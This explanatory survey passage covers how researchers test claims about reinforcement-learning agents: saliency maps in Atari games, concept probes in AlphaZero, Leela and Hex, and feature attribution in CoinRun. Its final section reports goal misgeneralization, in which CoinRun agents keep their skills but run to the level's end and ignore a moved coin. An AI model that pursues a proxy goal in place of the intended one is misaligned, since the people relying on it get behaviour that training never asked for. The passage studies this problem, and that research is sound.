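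In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers supported such claims. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that drew conclusions about agents from saliency maps, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers took the salient areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They provided further experimental evidence for only 3. For one, researchers added a pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pacman agent had followed in training, and the agent passed it by and repeated its old moves. For another, they turned a formation of Space Invaders ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before. For the third, about a submarine game, further runs confirmed that the agent mostly died from lack of oxygen.

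Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One stated that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims:

*concept X is salient → the agent has learned representation R → this results in behaviour B*

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is recognizing a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. Stated this way, the claim leads to separate predictions about the map and about the agent's play, either of which could be false.

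### Three classes of intervention

To test a claim of this form, researchers have to change the game, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of change:

| Class | Pixels | State of the game | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring the ball without moving it |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the screen, so that a tunnel is still a tunnel |
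| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player, which also alters its distance from every enemy |

Most saliency methods distort the image, which can produce pictures the game never would. The network's response to those pictures may not reflect its normal behaviour. A fat-hand intervention changes too much at once, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. Semantics-preserving interventions avoid both problems, but which interventions qualify depends on the concept being tested. For example, shifting only the bricks preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle.

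Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, for 40 million iterations. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They compared saliency maps made by blurring, object masking and gradients.

### Moving the tunnel

The first test started from a Breakout frame with a gap in the wall and high saliency on the gap. If the saliency came from recognising a tunnel, it should have followed the gap when the gap moved. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the gap weakened as it moved left and strengthened as it moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and separately mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together, but neither change restored the original pattern.

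The effect depended strongly on location, which refutes the idea that a tunnel by itself made the area salient. The agent could still be aiming at tunnels, because the test measured saliency and not where the ball went. If the agent's tunnels usually form in one part of the wall, it may have learned to aim only at gaps there.

To test whether the agent aims at gaps, an experimenter could open them in randomly chosen columns and record where the agent sends the ball. If it does aim at them, P(ball goes to column c | do(gap in c)) should be higher than P(ball goes to column c | do(no gap)) for most columns. If the agent keeps sending the ball to the same column wherever the gap is, its tunnels are a by-product of repeating the same shot.

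### Altering the displayed score

In Amidar, the player has to walk every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, even though the score has no effect on the game. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its route sees the same score at the same place every time. The agent could have learned which move goes with which score.

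Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways and followed 50 games of each kind for 1,000 time steps. They then correlated two differences from normal play, the change in reward and the change in the saliency of the score:

| Altered display | Correlation, object masking | Correlation, blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
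| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four alterations changed the reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. The paper's text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as insignificant, but its full results show that all are significant except the one for the fixed score. They are still weak, and even the highest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Part of that correlation may come from how the experimenters handled deaths. After a death, they set the saliency to zero and left the reward at its last value, so one early death shifts both the saliency and the reward differences from normal play.

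Changing only the score's pixels hurt the agent's play, so the agent depended on them and the saliency maps correctly highlighted them. However, the test shows that the score's saliency does not reveal how the score affects play.

How the agent uses the score is still unclear. Atrey and colleagues identify the two alterations with sudden jumps as the ones that degraded play. If the agent had memorised a move for each score, a frozen score or a countdown from 3,000 should have badly hurt its play too. The jumps may have hurt play only because the network had never seen any in training, and altering another patch of the screen at the same moments would show whether unfamiliarity alone is enough. To test for memorised moves, researchers could display the score from a different point on the agent's route and see whether the agent makes the turn it normally makes there.

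### Moving the enemies

Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies nearer or farther away. If closeness raises saliency, saliency should correlate negatively with distance in both cases.

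| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blurring, ordinary play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030* | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

*The paper prints −0.298, but the significance value beside it fits −0.030.

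With object masking, only one enemy showed the expected pattern in ordinary play, so the impression from watching the videos was largely mistaken. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the other methods either, but their figures for blurring show a modest correlation between saliency and distance for all five enemies. This correlation nearly disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies. Something other than distance may have raised saliency when enemies were near, such as junctions, where the agent has to choose a direction. The samples with moved enemies were smaller, so a weak effect of distance is still possible.

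This refutes the idea that an enemy becomes salient because it is close, but it doesn't show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. Testing that would require counting the agent's evasive moves.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

A map can also highlight all the right objects while the agent follows an unexpected rule. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the maps for agents playing Pong, a table-tennis game, highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a human player would watch. These agents easily beat the built-in opponent but could not return the ball once the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle.

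Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain why. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a proxy for the ball's height, and the agents rely on it. In one of their altered games, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball remains visible and the game is no harder, but performance drops. This is better evidence than hiding the paddle, because every object looks the same as in training.

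Blüml and colleagues make games simpler, since a lower score in a harder game could reflect the difficulty. People who had learned the original game did better on the simplified version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, one of the more robust agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. But a simpler game can still look unfamiliar to a network, so we can't tell from a drop alone which rule the agent had learned. In Pong, the explanation is convincing because the experimenters changed the suspected proxy itself.

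Low saliency can also mislead. Greydanus and colleagues found almost no saliency on the ball as it approached their Pong agent, and inferred that the agent exploited the game's predictability. But they blurred only the newest frame, and the network's memory could still have held the ball's path from earlier frames.

### Saliency tracked through training

Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the attention measure that Beylier and colleagues used for Pong. They first trace the network's output back to its last hidden layer and keep the units that account for 90% of the credit. They then trace each of these units back to the pixels and add up the credit within each object:

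h(object) = average over frames of the sum over units of (credit of the unit × share of its credit on the object)

They compute h on the same 50 frames at every checkpoint, so a change in h reflects a change in the network and not in the situations the agent reaches.

The Breakout experiment used ten agents for each of four algorithms: DQN, its variant QR-DQN, and two that train a policy directly, A2C and PPO. With all four, the agents' attention moved from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle before performance improved noticeably. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later returned their attention to the bricks, which received about 60% of it, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The reward curves could not have shown this difference, because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

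Selder and colleagues tested this reading by changing the colour of the bricks and measuring

Δr = (reward after the change − normal reward) / normal reward

Δr approached −1, an almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, altering a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The test confirms that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depend on the look of the bricks. It doesn't show what they use the bricks for, because an agent that aims at tunnels would fail in the same way as one that uses the bricks only to orient itself.

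The control is also relevant to a claim in Atrey and colleagues' survey, that DQN bases its value estimates in Breakout on the score pixels. These DQN agents played equally well with an altered display, so their choices did not depend on its usual appearance. Their value estimates could still have changed without changing which action had the highest estimate.

In their Pong experiments, Selder and colleagues repeated the test in which an agent can reach only one of two balls. Agents again preferred the ball that received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. The researchers did not test the link between attention to the agent's own paddle and the score.

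In a third set of experiments, an agent controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and had to press the button whose colour appeared on a screen. Agents relied mainly on their sense of the arm's position, which is enough when the buttons never move. Ten agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to the buttons than ten trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009), although a gradient-based map did not conclusively confirm the difference. Selder and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to the arm's position. The comparison shows that attention adapts to the task, but to test for overfitting, they would have to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones.

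Most of their results held across four saliency methods, but attention to the displayed score in Pong was much higher with gradients and blurring than with their main method. They suspect that the less precise maps assign some of the paddle's saliency to the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. *Feature salience* (2026) offers another possible reason. In image classifiers, saliency maps gave watermarks high importance whether or not the watermarks had been informative in training, and most methods gave results similar to those of a simple edge detector. Bright digits on a dark background have strong edges, so a score may be salient partly because of how it looks. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the Amidar agents.

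### Evaluations on robots

Recent evaluations have moved from games to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. These robots often learn by imitating demonstrations, so the results only partly apply to reinforcement learning. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mapped how much each image patch affected a robot's action by blurring random sets of patches and averaging the changes in the action. To evaluate the maps, they altered irrelevant parts of the scene in 1,000 episodes and correlated the change in the map with the change in the action. Across three kinds of alteration, the correlation was 0.64 to 0.78 for their maps and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights.

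These figures are much higher than those from Amidar, but they come from comparing maps with single actions, while Atrey and colleagues compared maps with the reward collected over a game. The test also favors Zhang and colleagues' method, because that method builds its maps from changes in the action.

Attention weights don't always reflect changes inside the network. When *STAR* (2026) edited a robot policy's internal activity, the policy's attention maps stayed nearly the same. *VLA-Trace* (2026) therefore covers the target object, the gripper, the robot's body and the background in turn, to check whether the robot needs the regions that its attention maps highlight.

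Zhang and colleagues also report that robots succeed less often on tasks where more of the saliency falls on irrelevant parts of the scene, with a correlation of −0.77. They tried five cut-offs for what counts as salient and highlight the one with the strongest correlation. The comparison mixes tasks from training with new ones, and unfamiliar scenes could both scatter the saliency and make the robot fail. Researchers would have to remove the irrelevant regions and see whether the robot succeeds more often to find out whether those regions cause the failures.

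## Chess and Hex: are human concepts present, and does the agent use them?

Saliency maps suit things that appear in one place in the image, such as a ball or a score. Many concepts that matter to chess players depend on several parts of the board. King safety, for example, depends on the pawns around the king and on every enemy piece that can attack the squares near it. Researchers look for such concepts with probes, and some have tracked them throughout training.

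### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the game's result. The search tries promising moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions with the network, and returns most often to the moves that turn out well. In its training games, AlphaZero ran 800 search simulations before each move.

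Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π(m) log p(m)

plus a penalty on large weights. Here v is the value estimate and z the actual result, p(m) is the probability that the network gave to move m, and π(m) is the share of the search's attention that the move received. The network thus gradually learns to propose at once the moves that the search needed many simulations to find.

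### Probes for every layer and checkpoint

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple concept equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates a position by summing handwritten terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves.

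For most concepts, they trained the probes on 100,000 positions from human games. Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 numbers for a position, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a separate probe:

predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training minimises the squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The second term drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few of the 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues wanted a weak probe because a powerful one could work out the concept by itself. But a weak probe can miss information. Suppose some units mark the square of an enemy queen that the agent can capture. The probe may keep only the squares where this happens most often, so a low score is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

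They scored each probe on 30,000 new positions:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the concept's mean)

If the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, the squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances of the true values from their mean add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1.

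Plotting the score against layer and training step gives a what-when-where plot, which shows what concept can be decoded, when in training, and where in the network. The positions are the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the score comes from the network.

The plots include two controls. At layer 0, the probe receives the raw input, and at step 0 it receives the activity of an untrained network. The number of pieces each player has, for example, is decodable from the input and from every later layer, so finding it in layer 15 is no evidence of learning. A third control replaces the concept with random numbers. The revised version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the probe's score on these numbers is zero everywhere, so the probes are not simply fitting arbitrary labels. None of these controls can distinguish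 a concept from another learned quantity that correlates with it.

### What became decodable, and when

Many concepts became easier to decode starting around training step 32,000 of one million. Stockfish's total score was barely decodable before step 16,000. Its r² after ten layers exceeded 0.75 by step 64,000 and levelled off around step 128,000. A second training run produced very similar plots. This is considerable overlap with human concepts for a network that had never received a human game or a Stockfish evaluation.

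AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. When White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 possible replies. The untrained network gave four standard replies a combined probability of 20%, as an even spread would. Between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, their combined probability rose to 80%. Because so many concepts and habits changed at once, we can't tell from the timing which concept improved the play.

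In well-trained networks, the probe scores for some concepts peaked in an early layer and then fell. These concepts included Stockfish's terms for threats and for imbalance (which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces), and a measure of material. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses them as intermediate results and then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. This is plausible, but a falling score doesn't show that a later step used the information. The score for threats also rose and then fell during training, so a stronger network can match a human concept less well than a weaker one.

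For many other concepts, the score rose until about layer 10 and then stayed level. McGrath and colleagues infer that later layers either select the move or compute something outside their list of concepts. Probes can only detect concepts that researchers think to test for, so *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches the network for concepts that human players lack.

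McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was much better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has more need to take the capture into account. The probe had apparently found a quantity that agrees with Stockfish's score in most positions but also reflects what is about to happen, so an r² above 0.75 was not enough to establish that the two were the same.

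### Regressing the value estimate on human concepts

Decodable concepts need not affect the network's output, so McGrath and colleagues also examined the value estimate directly. At each checkpoint, they fitted

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where the c's are human concepts computed from the board, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the weights approached the values in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

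McGrath and colleagues then fitted six of Stockfish's broader concepts, dividing each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. The weight on material rose from about step 16,000, and the weights on king safety, threats and mobility rose from about step 32,000. The weight on space, which depends on the safe squares in the centre, rose late and stayed low. They describe the concepts as "used" from these points on.

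The weights support a weaker claim, because a concept can gain weight by correlating with something that the regression leaves out. Suppose a network's value estimate never depends on mobility. Early in training it is 0.1 × material. Later it is 0.1 × material + 0.2 × free captures, where free captures are enemy pieces that the player can take without losing anything, minus those that the opponent can take. In these four invented positions, free captures happen to equal the average of material and mobility:

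| Material | Mobility | Free captures | Value early | Value later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A researcher who has only the columns for material and mobility can fit the early values exactly with weights of 0.1 and 0, and the later values exactly with 0.2 and 0.1. (The example leaves out tanh.) The network still gives material the same weight and has begun to respond to free captures, but the fitted weights make it look as if material counts twice as much as before and mobility has emerged. Adding 2 to a position's mobility without creating a free capture would leave its value unchanged, although the regression predicts a rise of 0.2.

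Overlapping concepts in the regression can also share weight. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack, so it probably overlaps with space, which may partly explain why space has a low weight.

The games also changed during training. The value estimate forecasts the results of AlphaZero's games against itself. When neither side can carry out an attack, an exposed king does little harm, so a good forecast should give it little weight. Once the attacks improve, exposed kings lead to losses. King safety may therefore have gained weight late because it began to affect results late, even if the network could have learned it earlier.

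Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, provides better support for the order. Before seeing the other results, he looked at 100 games from each of several matches between checkpoints. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better, and that the version from step 64,000 then stood out for its evaluation of king safety. This is one expert's impression, but it is based on the games themselves and matches the regression.

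Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy. To check, the researchers had checkpoints play each other from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between steps 64,000 and 128,000, the estimated rating gain was 152 points in the sharp openings and 123 in the quiet ones. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. It is weaker still because 58.4% of games from the quiet openings were drawn, compared with 33.8% from the sharp ones, and frequent draws shrink the measured rating gap even if both kinds of skill have improved equally.

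### What a probe cannot distinguish

McGrath and colleagues state that probing cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder, meaning something else in the network that varies with the concept. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't solve this, because the correlation usually holds there too.

Testing on a different kind of position can break some of these correlations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Their network was trained on Stockfish's evaluations, not on reward. The accuracy of their best kind of probe, out of three, fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For knight outposts, well-protected squares for a knight, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.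 Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were also trained only on ordinary positions, so part of the drop may come from proxies that the probes learned.

Researchers usually deal with confounders by intervening, but McGrath and colleagues use a pinned queen to show why this is hard in chess. Suppose a rook attacks a queen that stands directly in front of its own king. To test whether a network uses the concept "the queen can be captured", an experimenter would want to make the capture impossible without changing anything else. Moving the queen out of the rook's line puts the king in check. Removing the rook changes the material, the mobility and the threats. Atrey and colleagues would call either change a fat-hand intervention.

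The alternative is to edit the activity from which the probe reads the concept. McGrath and colleagues did not try this, and they warn that the edit may produce activity unlike any in normal play, so that the later layers compute nonsense.

### Editing the network and hiding concepts from it

Later researchers did intervene, mostly in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used Stockfish 8's concepts to measure what kind of move the network prefers:

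preference for concept c = sum over moves of p(m) × (c after the move − c before it)

If the network gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Sandmann and colleagues calculated which change in the network's activity would raise such a preference fastest, then shifted the activity in that direction or the opposite one. The unmodified network solved 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles. When they reduced its preference for moves that lessen the opponent's threats, it solved 92.4%. Shifting the activity in random directions helped much less.

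This goes beyond a probe, because the edit changed which moves the network chose. It doesn't show that the network represents threats, however. Sandmann and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on the output, so some shift towards riskier moves was to be expected. Puzzles also often reward a sacrifice, and any edit that favours bold moves might help. They themselves describe Stockfish's terms as stand-ins, since nobody knows how the network represents safety. (The same network also contains evidence of look-ahead, a separate question.)

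Another approach starts from the network and then looks for concepts. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split Leela's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and wrote a chess rule for some of them. They measured precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, the share of cases covered by the rule in which the feature was active. One feature marked enemy pieces that a pawn could capture, with 97.0% precision and 86.6% recall, so the rule describes it well. Another was active only on squares of the same colour as the player's king, with 100% precision but 8.6% recall. Lin and colleagues attribute such low recalls to rules that are broader than the feature. For example, a feature for squares from which a bishop could attack the king would also have 100% precision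 under this rule, because a bishop always stays on squares of one colour.

Lin and colleagues then removed features and measured how the probability of a move changed. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for another check. They traced the checkmating move's low probability to features associated with the defence of a pawn on another square. Removing a feature directly tests whether the network uses it, although what the feature means still depends on how well the rule fits.

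Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how much a concept matters by hiding it during training. They studied the neural network that evaluates positions in recent versions of Stockfish. For each concept, they trained a handicapped network without the positions in which the concept was present, and compared playing strengths in matches. The concepts ranged from being the only side with a queen to a deliberately pointless one, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They found the accuracy of linear probes a somewhat unreliable guide to importance. Hiding a concept is also imprecise, because it removes everything else those positions could have taught the network.

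### Hex: positions that require the concept

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Pieces never move, and no game ends in a draw. Good players know many patterns, such as the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other and the pieces connect.

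In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style agent that played Hex on a 9-by-9 board. They chose nine concepts, including the bridge, several larger connecting patterns and "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards and trained probes to distinguish boards with the pattern from boards where they had scattered its pieces at random.

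As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the network's activity for these shuffled boards. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. They subtracted the accuracy on shuffled boards from the accuracy on real ones and called the difference "concept selectivity". Probes easily detected ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge, but concept selectivity for ladders was low, perhaps because ladders have few possible positions.

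Probes for the other patterns scored well above the shuffled-cell control. But in the boards without the pattern, its pieces were scattered, so a network that encoded only how close together pieces are could also have raised the probe's score. The control can't separate these explanations because shuffling the cells destroys both the closeness and the pattern. A stricter comparison would use boards with the same pieces equally close together, but one cell out of place.

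Lovering and colleagues therefore added behavioural tests in which the agent has to use the pattern to win, with 100 boards per concept. For the bridge, they connected Black's two pieces to the top and bottom edges and extended White's chains up to the bridge from both sides. White then plays into one of the two empty cells. Black wins if it takes the other cell and loses otherwise.

The tests need a threat of losing because AlphaZero's reward is the same for a quick win and a slow one. In one won position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. It passed fewer tests on boards where White posed no immediate threat, often because it won more slowly. An agent that fails such a test may still be able to use the concept when it has to.

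By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all seven connecting and blocking patterns. It did worse with dead cells, which it still filled in about a quarter of the tests. A wasted move doesn't change the result of a won game, so the agent may fill dead cells more because the reward doesn't penalise it than because it fails to recognise them.

### Search, the bare network and the probes

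Lovering and colleagues ran the tests both with the search and with the network's move probabilities alone. With search, the pass rate began to rise about halfway through training. The network alone improved later, and could use the bridge about 60% of the way through. The probes began to improve only after the behavioural tests had, and both levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds the concepts first and the network then learns them, which fits the way AlphaZero trains its network to imitate the search.

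But the search may not have needed the concepts. In the bridge test, White threatens to win on the next move, so a search that covers Black's reply and White's answer can find the right move without the concept of a bridge. The network without search cannot try out moves, so when it passes a test, that is better evidence that it has learned something about the pattern. Even so, Lovering and colleagues point out that one general rule, interrupting the opponent's chain when it is about to win, would be enough for all the connecting patterns.

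The order of improvement also depends on how improvement is measured. For both pass rates and probe accuracy, the first improvement meant a rise of 5% over the starting level. The two measures have different scales and starting levels, so one could reach its threshold earlier even if the ability it measures did not develop first.

Lovering and colleagues did not run a counterfactual study, in which they would have changed the representation of a concept and observed the effect on play. They also did not establish whether the agent misplays the boards on which the probe misses the pattern. This would be easy to check, but the two errors could occur together because the board is hard. A stronger test would remove the direction that the probe associates with the bridge from the network's activity. If the bare network then failed the bridge tests but still passed the others, and an equally large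 edit in a random direction had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the network uses a representation of the bridge.

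## CoinRun and mazes: is the agent after the coin or the place where the coin usually is?

In Hex, experimenters could build boards on which an agent without the concept would lose. Training data alone sometimes contain no comparable test, because two quantities coincide in every episode.

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to test how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates the levels, so the obstacles differ each time, but the character always starts at the far left and the coin always lies at the far right.

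An agent that runs to the coin and an agent that runs to the right-hand end behave identically in all of these levels. If a researcher measures the agent's distance from the coin when each episode ends, that distance shrinks as the reward rises, but it is also the distance from the end of the level. Collecting more episodes doesn't help. Neither does a regression on both distances, because they are always equal and any weights with the same sum fit equally well. To tell the two agents apart, the researcher needs levels in which the coin is somewhere else.

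### A coin feature inside the network

In 2020, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about 1 level in 200. They then examined which objects affected its value estimate. In this game, that estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level.

Their method, attribution, shares out the credit for an output, like the attention measure for Pong, but among the numbers in a middle layer instead of among pixels. For each number, they calculated

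credit = number × average slope of the value estimate with respect to that number

where the average is taken while the whole layer's activity grows from zero to its actual level. The credits add up to the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with the layer at zero. The team grouped the layer's 32 channels into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. The labels included saws, coins and enemies moving left.

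Coins usually received positive credit and enemies negative credit. In one frame, the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall in the background as if it were a coin, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98%.

The team tested two of the features by editing the network's connections so that later layers no longer received them. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character had hit when it failed:

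| Network | Failed at a saw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the two features to avoid those hazards. The rise in the last column may come from enemies that turned around. However, the edited network must still have detected many saws by some means other than the saw feature, because the original network failed at a saw in 32.20% of levels when the team made the saws invisible.

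The team did not remove the coin feature, so the evidence that the coin matters comes from attribution alone. They also explained that attribution can mislead here because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its output in ordinary levels is the same either way, but attribution credits the coin with 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second.

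Training on more varied levels had already removed one other proxy, the time elapsed in a level. When the team trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly over each episode, apparently because the network had memorised how long each level took. That agent completed fewer than 65% of new levels, compared with over 99% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. But adding more levels cannot separate the coin from the end of the level if the coin is always at the end.

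### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. An agent that died or got stuck would instead be an example of capability failure.

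The share of coins collected is a poor measure of whether the agent is after the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and found that it collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

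Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the behaviour of an agent that cannot see the coin. Compared with this baseline, their agents less often reached the end without the coin. The coin may therefore have attracted them slightly, or its unfamiliar position may have made them get stuck more often.

Two further experiments narrowed down what the agent had learned instead. First, Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimate for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the wall at the end passable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Training had apparently produced a policy that moved right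 and a value estimate that recognised the end wall. A researcher who had looked only at the value estimate would have correctly ruled out the coin but predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

Coins raised the value estimate of the 2020 agent but not of this one, though the two agents are only loosely comparable. Both learned with the PPO algorithm and had no memory, but the 2020 agent trained for ten times as many steps, had a network with fewer layers, and played an earlier version of the game that displays the character's speed as two grey squares. The measurements also differed, because the 2020 team calculated the coin's credit in levels where it lay beside the end wall, whereas Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without the coin.

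jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, presented an early version of the work that applied the 2020 team's tools to levels with a moved coin. This did not settle the matter either. The agent they examined had trained on the earlier version of CoinRun, but the test levels came from the later one, so the grey squares disappeared at the same time as the coin moved.

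### How many training levels have to differ

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents skip the coin much less often in the test, and larger percentages reduced skipping further.

It is surprising that such a small share is effective, because an agent that ignores the coin misses very few coins. If an agent that runs to the right still collects 59% of the moved coins, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, then moving the coin in 2% of levels makes it miss 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of all coins, which is too small a loss to notice on a reward curve.

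In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins placed elsewhere.

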